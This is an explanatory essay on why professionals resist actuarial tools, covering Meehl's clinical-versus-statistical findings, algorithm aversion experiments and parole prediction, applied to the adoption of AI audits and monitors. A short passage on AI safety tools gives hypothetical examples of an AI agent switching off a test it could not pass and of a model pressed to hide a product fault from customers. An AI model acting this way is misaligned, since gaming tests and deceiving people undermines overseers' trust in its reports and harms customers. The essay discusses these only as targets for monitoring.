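# How professional turf and algorithm aversion shape the adoption of AI safety tools

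## Actuarial tools, expert judgment and two explanations of resistance

An actuarial tool is a fixed rule, score or statistical model that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, such as whether a patient will recover or a borrower will repay. Researchers have compared such tools with the forecasts of trained professionals since the 1920s, and in the great majority of comparisons the tool has done as well or better. Professionals have still often ignored the tools, overruled them or kept them out of the workplace. Many psychologists attribute this to how individuals react when they see a machine make a mistake, while sociologists have looked at how professions protect their work. Some of the tools may also not have been good enough. The dispute has now reached companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), where experts must decide how far to rely on automated systems that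 test the companies' models and monitor their AI agents.

### A four-question score

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will be back within thirty days of going home, so that a nurse can visit them first. Its tool consists of four questions. Is the patient over 75? Was there another hospital stay in the past six months? Does the patient live alone? Does the patient take more than ten medicines? Each yes counts one point, and a clerk looks up how earlier patients with the same total fared. With invented figures for a thousand earlier patients, the table might look like this:

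| Points | Patients | Back within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 3 | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

An 81-year-old woman who lives alone, takes three medicines and has had no other recent stay gets two points, so her predicted chance of return is 20 percent. Any clerk with the same file will get the same figure.

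Clinical judgment is an expert's informal weighing of a case. The term comes from medicine and psychology, but it also covers a loan officer sizing up an applicant. A ward doctor might read the woman's file, talk with her for ten minutes and decide that she seems too confused to manage at home. If the hospital's rule is to visit only patients with three or four points and the doctor sends the nurse anyway, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

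That rule would send the nurse to 250 of the thousand patients, of whom 95 would have come back to hospital and 155 would not. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a tool wrongly flags, is 155 out of the 815 patients who stayed well, or 19 percent. Even at this seemingly tolerable rate, 62 percent of the nurse's visits (155 of 250) would be unnecessary, and a nurse who notices may stop hurrying to make them. Alert fatigue is this decline in attention to warnings when most of them are false or unimportant.

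The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that tools and experts differ in how they combine facts, not in whether those facts are hard numbers or impressions. A tool can rely heavily on experts' observations as long as a fixed rule combines them. The doctor's impression of confusion could become a fifth yes-or-no question. One scale from 1941 for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock even had psychiatrists rate whether a patient's character was "anal" or "oral".

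### The accuracy record

The earliest comparison of expert judgment with a statistical method that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted favourable and unfavourable facts about 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than his count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude test score and high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They matched the equation for women and did worse for men. The gap was much larger for a scale that predicted whether patients would improve after electroshock. Among the 139 patients who did not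 improve, the scale was right about 85 percent of the time and psychiatrists about 49 percent.

Paul Meehl gathered about twenty such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every one. (Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.) The book upset many clinicians and set off decades of further comparisons.

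William Grove and four colleagues pooled these in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, published in 2000. It covers 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole violation to business failures and football games. The statistical predictions had an average advantage of about 10 percent, according to Palo Alto University's summary. In an earlier account of the same data, Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the tool, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were rough ties. In his 1996 preface to the 1954 book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the exceptions at "not more than 5 percent", though eight in 136 is closer to 6 percent.

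The researchers had hoped to find a field in which clinicians excel, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Clinicians' experience and years of schooling also made little difference to their accuracy relative to the tool. The conditions favored the clinicians, because in most of the studies they had all of the tool's information and more. In no study did the tool have all of the clinicians' information and more.

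Later reviews reached similar conclusions but made smaller claims. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies, spanning 56 years, that dealt only with predictions by mental health practitioners. They found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate, with a gain of 13 percent in the most stringent subset. The gain varied with the type of prediction, the formula and the information available to each side. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a more recent, pre-registered meta-analysis on criminal offending, covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments. It found that total scores on the tools predicted significantly better than unstructured judgment.

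Grove and Meehl attribute the success of crude sums mostly to consistency. Meehl compared them to a supermarket checkout, where the cashier adds up the prices instead of guessing the total from a look at the trolley. Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he fitted an equation to imitate each clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the evidence as that clinician usually did but without the lapses. The effect is small, but researchers have replicated it in 15 studies.

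The basic finding is solid, but it implies less than its admirers sometimes suggest. Nearly half of the 136 studies were ties, and a tie favours the tool only if the tool is cheaper, as it usually is. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But Grove and Meehl also mention a commercial test report, priced at $30 a case, that clinicians could undercut if they did as well as the report and needed less than an hour.

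The studies also compare a tool alone with a person alone. Most workplaces give the tool to a person, who may ignore it or follow it even when it is wrong, and comparing their solo accuracy does not show how well that arrangement will work. A single accuracy figure also hides the fact that two methods can disagree because one raises the alarm more readily. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors largely to such thresholds, so the better method for a given disease depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The quality of the underlying studies is also open to question, even where the direction of their results is not. Viljoen reviewed nine earlier reviews of violence and offending risk because the nature and quality of the evidence for the tools seemed unclear, despite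 widespread belief in them.

### What clinicians objected, and the replies

Grove and Meehl answered seventeen objections they had heard from practitioners. They thought a few were interesting and the large majority were "confused, uninformed, or tendentious".

Formulas and expert judgment often disagree about the same person, which answers the most diplomatic objection, that there is no conflict because good clinicians use both. If a formula predicts that Jones will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that Jones will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject Jones, so somebody has to ask which method is right more often.

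Another objection is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician deals with a unique individual. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds, and a doctor who replies that percentages are beside the point because no two patients are alike. No one would accept that answer. They also imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds matter even for a single game. Grove and Meehl do concede a real problem, which is that every person belongs to many groups with different statistics, and no formula settles which group to use. When Meehl was 75, for example, a damaged heart valve raised his chance of dying within the year, and a daily five-mile walk lowered it.

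Some clinicians objected that actuarial prediction is cold. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor can choose penicillin because of the statistics and still be kind to the patient, and that a practitioner who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. To the objection that the important information is qualitative, they answer that anything that can be written down can be coded. Coding loses some nuance, but the clinicians in the studies had that nuance and still did not predict more accurately than the statistical methods. Other clinicians said that their aim was to change behaviour rather than predict it, but choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will improve the odds.

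Some clinicians accept the studies but believe that they apply only to other clinicians. Grove and Meehl call this narcissism and ask for a track record. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be one of them needs evidence. Feedback on their mistakes may not be enough for clinicians to catch up. Goldberg gave his judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still fell well short of an equation with four equally weighted inputs. A statistician can also use the same feedback to improve the formula.

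Grove and Meehl's replies are weakest on the objection about fit. Clinicians worried that a formula from another clinic might not suit their own patients, or that the world would change and leave it out of date. Grove and Meehl answer that simple sums do remarkably well even with equal or scrambled weights, and that the clinician's own experience also comes from other places and earlier years. They add that a clinic in doubt can have a trainee tally the formula's hits and misses. These replies are sensible for a score with a handful of items, though the tally helps only if someone keeps it. They are much less obviously right for a complex model with thousands of inputs, and Grove and Meehl admit that they know of no general evidence on how fast formulas go out of date.

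Several of the replies amount to the claim that the clinician has the same faults as the formula. This is a fair answer to anyone who must choose between them, but it leaves open whether the better of the two is good enough for a hospital to act on.

### The broken leg

Even Meehl took one objection seriously. Suppose a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Casts are too rare to have been included in the equation, so the sociologist should obviously ignore its prediction.

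How far does the example stretch? Take 100 yes-or-no predictions in which expert and tool agree on 80. On those 80 they have the same number of hits. On the other 20 exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 12 of the 20, the expert finishes four hits ahead. In general the expert's lead is

d(2q − 1)

where d is the share of cases on which the two disagree and q is the share of those disagreements that the expert gets right. The lead is positive only if q is more than one half. Experts almost never show a clear lead, and Grove and Meehl conclude that what experts take for broken legs are usually nothing of the kind.

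This argument holds for the average, which favours the tools, but it doesn't settle the ties. Suppose the expert is right in 14 of the 20 disagreements and finishes with 59 hits against the tool's 51. That expert's departures from the tool are valuable, yet an eight-point gap falls below Grove and Meehl's cutoff, so the study is counted as a tie. Grove and Meehl raise a related problem. Most disagreements probably arise because the expert weighs the ordinary facts unevenly, not because of any special fact, and many careless overrides could hide a few excellent ones. Discouraging all overrides might then make matters worse. In 1996 they knew of no study on the question.

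They argue that the original example is so convincing because anyone can see the cast, and because its effect on cinema-going is close to certain and does not depend on anybody's theory or training. An override is justified when a fact meets both conditions and the formula has not already counted it, and experts should apply this test strictly. In the hospital example, a patient with four points who is flying home to another country tomorrow will not be back on the ward, so the nurse can skip the visit. A doctor's feeling that a patient has the determination to cope meets neither condition. The feeling may be right, but one would want to see how often such feelings had been right before.

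### Aversion, jurisdiction or a bad tool

After answering the objections, Grove and Meehl asked why clinicians kept making them. They thought poor scientific education was the biggest cause. Other causes they listed included a general dislike of being outdone by computers, attachment to one's theories, and fear for one's job. If 20 social workers write reports for judges and two of them with a formula could do as well, the other 18 have reason to worry. Later researchers have mostly studied two of these causes separately.

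Algorithm aversion is choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated it in experiments in 2015. If it is a real effect, it is a tendency of individuals, so it should appear even in people with no career at stake, such as students making forecasts for small prizes. It should grow after a visible mistake and depend little on whose work the algorithm does. It should also appear in private, case-by-case choices, without anyone organising. Any explanation based on algorithm aversion must also account for evidence of the opposite tendencies. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it came from an algorithm, and automation bias is accepting an automated system's output when one's own evidence shows it to be wrong.

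The other explanation draws on *The System of Professions* (1988) by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Abbott uses "jurisdiction" to mean a profession's recognised right to do a kind of work and to judge who else may do it. A profession claims a problem by showing that its knowledge allows its members to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (quoted in Waring and Martin's *Muscling in and Making Space*, 2025). That knowledge has to be abstract enough to apply to new problems, as medical knowledge was when doctors took over the treatment of alcoholism and hyperactivity in children. Professions compete for work in public opinion, in the law and in the workplace. A contest may end with one profession in sole control, one working under another, or the two dividing up the clients or the tasks.

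If professionals resist a tool to defend their jurisdiction, their resistance should follow a different pattern. It should be collective and come from the occupation whose central task is at stake, and it can begin before the tool has made any mistakes. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) points to the lobbying and publicity campaigns through which professional bodies try to keep certain skilled tasks for their members. Abbott had studied such conflict in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) by counting lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. He found that the English lawyers' main rival was the state. In 1897, one lawyer called any move towards land registration "a public calamity". Land transfers were a major part of solicitors' work, and a public register threatened to reduce some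 of that work to clerical tasks.

Defence of jurisdiction should also look much the same when the rival is human. Waring and Martin interviewed staff in English hospitals where geriatricians, doctors who specialise in old age, had begun to take part in the care of older surgical patients. No algorithm was involved. One surgeon nonetheless recalled being wary of "another clinician making decisions on patients without my direct involvement", which is very close to what doctors say about software. Surgeons gave way most readily on tasks before and after the operation, which they valued less. (The lead geriatricians picked many of the interviewees, so the sample may flatter them.)

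The theory also allows for professions to welcome a new tool. Abbott thought that professions need to hand down work that has become "dangerously routine". Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres where AI now outlines the healthy organs that radiation must avoid. The staff were overwhelmingly in favour. The software took over tedious drawing, and the oncologist still approved every outline. By contrast, *When is AI “just another innovation”?* singles out the worry that when a tool issues its own verdict on a case, its output can seem to compete with professional judgment in real time. A theory that can accommodate both resistance and welcome risks explaining everything, so it is useful only if one can say beforehand which tasks a profession regards as its core. One reviewer of Abbott's book, in *The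 system of professions*, concedes that it can indicate where professions will fight but not who will win.

Resisters are sometimes right about the tool, though both explanations assume they are wrong. A tool may be less accurate in a busy ward than in the study that recommended it. Its false alarms may waste more time than its correct ones save. It may be accurate on average but have a much higher false positive rate for one group of people than for another. Or it may lack information that the experts have. Baeza and colleagues cite a study of an American hospital where AI tools used only the images, while the radiologists also knew the patients' histories and other test results. If faults like these explain the resistance, the complaints should be specific enough for an outsider to check, people with nothing to lose from the tool should make them too, and they should fade when somebody fixes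 the tool.

Resistance rarely has a single cause. A profession defending its turf has a strong reason to emphasize a tool's real faults, and a doctor who has seen the tool fail may join a campaign that began for other reasons. Algorithm aversion is by definition a preference for the less accurate adviser, so nobody can diagnose it without first finding out which adviser is more accurate where the tool is used.

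The AI safety tools that raise these questions today are automated audits and internal monitors. In an automated audit, AI models test another model by devising scenarios, questioning it and grading its behaviour. One model might play a manager who presses the model under test, over a long conversation, to hide a product fault from customers, and another might then grade the transcript for honesty. An internal monitor is an automated system that reads the activity of AI agents inside a company and flags misbehaviour for review. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code, and a monitor might flag one that has switched off a test it could not pass. Many of these graders and monitors are language models, which makes them far more complicated than a four-question score, and the 136 studies did not measure their accuracy. A monitor's usefulness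 also depends on its coverage, the share of AI activity that it examines.

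## Experiments on trust after a visible error

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied students and online workers who made forecasts for a few dollars. They suspected that people start out willing to use a statistical model but abandon it after seeing it make mistakes. Their example is a commuter whose detour turns out to be slower. Drivers readily dismiss the mistake if they chose the detour themselves, but many will hesitate to trust a satnav again if they were following its directions.

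### Betting on a model

In the first experiment, 361 laboratory participants, mostly in their early twenties, acted as admissions officers at a business school. For each of a series of real former students, they saw eight facts, such as admissions test scores and interview quality, and predicted the student's rank among classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer and career progress two years later. A statistical model that the researchers had built from the same kind of data also predicted each student's rank.

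The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third saw both sets, and a control group skipped this stage. All participants then moved on to ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They chose once, for all ten, whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's.

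The model was the better choice in every group. In the paid round, its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, while the participants' were off by 27. Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were far less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. Of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 61 saw the model outperform them, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

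Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more experiments that varied this design. The last column of the table compares people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. Its figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published significance tests.

| Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Average miss, model | Average miss, human | Drop in share choosing the model |
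|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 in the laboratory | Business student's percentile | Own forecasts | 22.1 | 26.6 | about 40 points |
| 206 in the laboratory | Business student's percentile | Own forecasts | 22.6 | 28.6 | no comparison group |
| 410 online | US state's rank by airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.5 | 8.9 | about 13 points |
| 1,036 online | US state's rank by airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.3 | 8.3 | about 15 points |
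| 354 in the laboratory | Business student's percentile | Another person's forecasts | 22.0 | 26.6 | about 23 points |

Seeing a model make errors does make people less likely to choose it, but the size of the effect varies about threefold. It was smallest in the two airline experiments, where the model's errors were half as large as the participants'. In the smaller experiment, people who had seen the model outperform them were not significantly less likely to choose it. The researchers repeated the experiment with a thousand people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the larger sample confirmed the effect.

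The experiment with 206 people varied the payment rule. More people chose their own forecasts over the model's when they could earn a dollar by coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. They thought no less of the model than the other participants did, but they were more confident in their own chances.

### What people learned from the mistakes

Participants had some reason to drop the business school model, which was not very good. If students are spread evenly across the percentiles, a forecaster who answers "50" every time will miss by 25 on average. The model missed by 22, which is only a little better, and the participants missed by 27, which is worse. People in the control group guessed that the model would be within five percentiles 47 percent of the time. Judging by its winnings, the actual rate was about 18 percent. Those who had watched the model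 perform guessed 28 percent, which was much closer.

Participants had therefore learned something correct about the model, but they learned less about their own accuracy. The control group expected 37 percent of their own forecasts to land within five percentiles of the actual result. People who had just made 15 forecasts and seen the results still expected 27 percent. The true figure was about 14 percent.

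Confidence ratings, on a scale from one to five, show a similar gap. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among participants who had seen only the model perform. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own performance, a difference small enough to be chance. Across the four experiments that allowed the comparison, seeing the model perform always lowered confidence in it. Seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment, where participants judged another person's forecasts instead of their own. In that experiment, confidence fell by similar amounts for the other person (from 3.11 to 2.79) and the model (from 3.30 to 2.86).

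None of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the same mistake by a human and by a model, although the paper is usually summarized as finding that people forgive a human more readily than a machine for the same error. The researchers infer the greater forgiveness because the human mistakes were larger on average yet reduced confidence in the human less. The inference is fair, but some of the forgiveness looks like leniency toward oneself, since people chose the model more often when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves. The researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, which brings their account closer to the explanation based on professional turf.

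The results are evidence against an older idea that people stick with human judgment because they hope for perfect forecasts and think only a human could deliver them. Every group thought the model was more likely than the human to get a forecast exactly right. In the large airline experiment, even people who expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves were less likely to choose it if they had seen it perform (55 percent, compared with 63 percent of those who had not).

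Participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing facts consistently. They also thought humans were better at spotting exceptions when the cases were students, but not when they were states. Meehl's clinicians had similar confidence in their own ability to spot unusual patients. When participants had equal confidence in the model and the human, most chose the human, so the model had to seem clearly better before most would choose it.

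### A little control

In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. They asked 288 laboratory participants to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In one group, people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, and 32 percent chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 76 percent chose it. In a third, they could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73 percent chose it. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the first group, chiefly because more of their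 members relied on the model.

People who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by less than five on average. In an experiment with 816 online workers that also tested tighter limits, participants apparently wanted some say in the forecast but hardly cared how much. Uptake was 71 percent with a limit of ten percentiles, 71 percent with five and 68 percent with two, compared with 47 percent when no change was possible.

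In an airline version of the experiment with 1,040 online workers, letting participants overrule ten forecasts raised uptake of the model from 47 to 77 percent, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing. Some participants who accepted the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost its advantage.

A final experiment followed 818 people through two rounds. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round stayed about as satisfied with their method after learning how far off it had been, while those who had been stuck with the model's own forecasts became less satisfied. For the second round, 30 percent of the people who had been able to adjust it handed over to the model entirely, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. The second-round errors were as follows:

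| Method chosen for the second round | Average miss, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to ten | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjustable without limit | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People picked their own method, so the table partly reflects who picked what. Still, small adjustments did the forecasts no measurable harm.

Other researchers have replicated the main result. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 online participants to predict hourly bicycle rentals. When people could adjust the model's forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 74 percent chose to use it, compared with 51 percent when they could not change it. The average error was 110 bicycles when they could adjust the forecast and 128 when they could not. Half the participants also saw charts of how the model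 used weather and time of day. Uptake was 64 percent with the charts and 60 percent without, which was not a significant difference, although the study was too small to detect a slight effect. People who could use the forecasts freely did at least as well as those who could adjust them only within a limit. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions.

This remedy may not suit a hospital or a bank. The experiments gave the model and the human the same facts, so a participant could rarely know anything that justified a large change. Professionals sometimes know a decisive fact that the model lacks, and a limit of two percentiles would stop them from acting on it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Robert Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error and their small ones were unnecessary. The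 restriction that did best in the laboratory would therefore prevent the adjustments that helped these companies. If it works at all in such a firm, it will work by making people comfortable, and the firm would need another way to handle the rare case in which the expert knows better.

### Appreciation and expertise

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached an apparently opposite conclusion in a paper subtitled "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment". According to Protte and Mir Djawadi's summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people were more likely to follow identical advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person. They were also often more confident in it, despite knowing little about how the algorithm worked.

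The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because they answer different questions. Researchers often measure the influence of advice by how far it moves someone:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a parcel weighs 10 kilos, an algorithm says 15, and you settle on 12. You have given the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4. If the same advice from a person would have moved you only to 11, a weight of 0.2, you have shown algorithm appreciation. Now suppose you must choose either your own estimate or the algorithm's. You give your own estimate more weight, so you may well keep it. If the algorithm is more accurate, you have then shown algorithm aversion, even though your opinion of algorithms hasn't changed.

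I think this is a large part of the answer, and the follow-up experiments support it. Uptake rose sharply once the choice was no longer all or nothing.

Whether people have seen the algorithm fail also matters. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, as one would expect from Logg's results. But people also reject models without seeing them make a mistake. Participants in the follow-up had only read the model's average error, and at most 47 percent accepted it when they could not change it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts still accepted less of the advice over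 time. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own opinion. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some of the decisions.

The type of task may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite evidence that people often reject algorithmic input in medicine, criminal justice and military matters even when it agrees with the human decision.

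The two sides agree that people with more expertise rely less on algorithms. Logg and her colleagues found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen had reported in 1986 that people who knew more about the subject relied less on a statistical rule and performed worse. The general public's willingness to take algorithmic advice is therefore a poor guide to how specialists will receive it.

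### Cadets and admissions officers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of these rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and interprets this as algorithm aversion that military training had not reduced.

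The 45 percent figure almost certainly means something else. The cadets faced 516 such rounds, and about half would have carried correct advice. The paper counts 229 rejections of that advice, or nearly nine in ten. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, and at that rate correct advice would have contradicted their first answer in only about 60 rounds. Most of the "rejections" must be cases in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

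Comparing how people responded to the AI and to the human analyst is a better test, and the cadets switched about as often for one as for the other. They switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, which is a sensible response to that information.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how college admissions officers respond to algorithmic scores in their actual work. They built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university and showed officers a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random, beside each of 19,545 applications. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from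 zero.

The experiment is valuable because it studied a real decision with real consequences, but its result is imprecise. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise admissions by about a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the scores or only disregarded small differences between them. It can't show algorithm aversion, because the models predicted the university's own past decisions. An officer who departed from the score was departing from what colleagues had usually done, and there is no basis for saying that the score was more accurate than the officer.

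Other professionals do seem to tell good scores from bad ones. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow the displayed risk score when it was incorrect, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

### When the algorithm does the checking

People also react to algorithms that check up on them. Protte and Mir Djawadi had 170 students draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student per session won €15 times the reported number, so a report of six was worth €90. Nearly all the cards were twos. Either a human or a machine then decided whether to check the winner's card and whether to cut the prize for a false report. A student who drew a two and reported a six had a 40 percent chance of a penalty but could still expect €60, against €30 for an honest report.

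When students knew these rules, whether a human or a machine did the checking made no significant difference. About half lied in either case, and most of the liars exaggerated only modestly. When the rules were secret, 18 of 38 students claimed the maximum when a machine checked, compared with 9 of 43 when a human did. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly, so the machine mainly affected the size of the lies. The groups were small, and the result should be replicated before a policy is based on it. But it suggests that keeping the rules of an automated check secret, the obvious way to stop people from gaming it, can backfire.

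### How far the results carry over to professionals

Surveys suggest that the reluctance extends beyond students. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. They also cite a survey of 240 firms, in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. Neither survey shows that seeing an algorithm make a mistake caused the reluctance. The researchers say experiments with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

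Professionals may behave differently from the students in these experiments. Betting on oneself in the first experiment cost 40 cents on average, and people who would do so at that price might not if a patient's health depended on it. On the other hand, a professional who makes a mistake by following a tool may have to answer for it, which the students did not have to do.

The 2015 participants also got quick feedback, seeing the right answer seconds after each forecast. Doctors often never find out how a diagnosis turned out, and financial advisers may wait years, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out. In such settings, both the tool's errors and the expert's can go unseen for a long time. The kind of aversion seen in 2015 should therefore be strongest where a tool's mistakes are easy to see and the expert's are not, such as when software raises a false alarm that a specialist spends an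 afternoon disproving.

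## Parole and bail decisions

Parole boards and judges get lopsided feedback. If a parole board releases a prisoner early and he robs a shop, the mistake is public and newspapers may name the officials responsible, but nobody finds out when the board refuses a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble. Courts that set bail, the terms on which a defendant may go home to await trial, are in the same position. Researchers have offered these officials actuarial tools for almost a century, and several have recorded in detail what the officials did with them.

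### From Burgess's table to the federal guidelines

Early American parole decisions were haphazard and rested mainly on brief interviews, according to Gross. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes a 1926 prison escape in Illinois in which inmates killed a deputy warden. Police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed a commission of independent experts that included Ernest Burgess, who built his score for its report. Illinois turned to a formula during a scandal about the people making parole decisions, long before Meehl showed that formulas tend to predict better.

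Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains how the score worked. Burgess sorted his 3,000 parolees by 21 facts, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man earned a point for every category he belonged to whose members had broken parole less often than parolees in general. If first offenders had a below-average violation rate, for instance, each first offender got a point. Burgess then worked out how often men with similar totals had broken parole. His published table covers 1,000 men:

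| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Only four of the 208 men with 14 or more points broke parole, which is useful to a board looking for safe releases. The table was much weaker at identifying individual violators. A clerk who predicted success for everybody would be wrong about the 285 men who broke parole. A clerk who predicted failure for every man with six points or fewer would miss 209 violators and be wrong about 34 other men, making 243 errors, or 15 percent fewer. The sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan did a similar calculation for 22 published tables and found an average reduction in errors of 16 percent. Too many prisoners had middling scores, for which no firm prediction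 was possible.

Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* recounts that in the 1930s Illinois employed sociologists to score every male prisoner of the state penitentiary who came before the parole board. The score was an aid to the board, which still made the decision. Illinois kept using versions of Burgess's method for decades, but in the mid-1950s it was still the only state to collect such data and use them continuously. Laune suspected that knowing a prisoner personally would add something to the files, so he asked several inmates to guess how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check 110 of the guesses. The inmates had done slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither had done much better than predictions based on the overall rate.

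Grove and Meehl left open the question of how fast formulas go out of date, but parole researchers had collected some evidence. Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 released in the following six months. The regular progression in the first group's results became erratic in the second's. In Illinois, parolees of 1939 and 1940 broke parole markedly less often than the state's 1938 table predicted, at every level of the score. The table may still have ranked the men properly, but its percentages were wrong. Ohlin's remedy was to revise the table every year with the latest results. Clinicians had reason to worry about outdated formulas, at least where nobody revised them.

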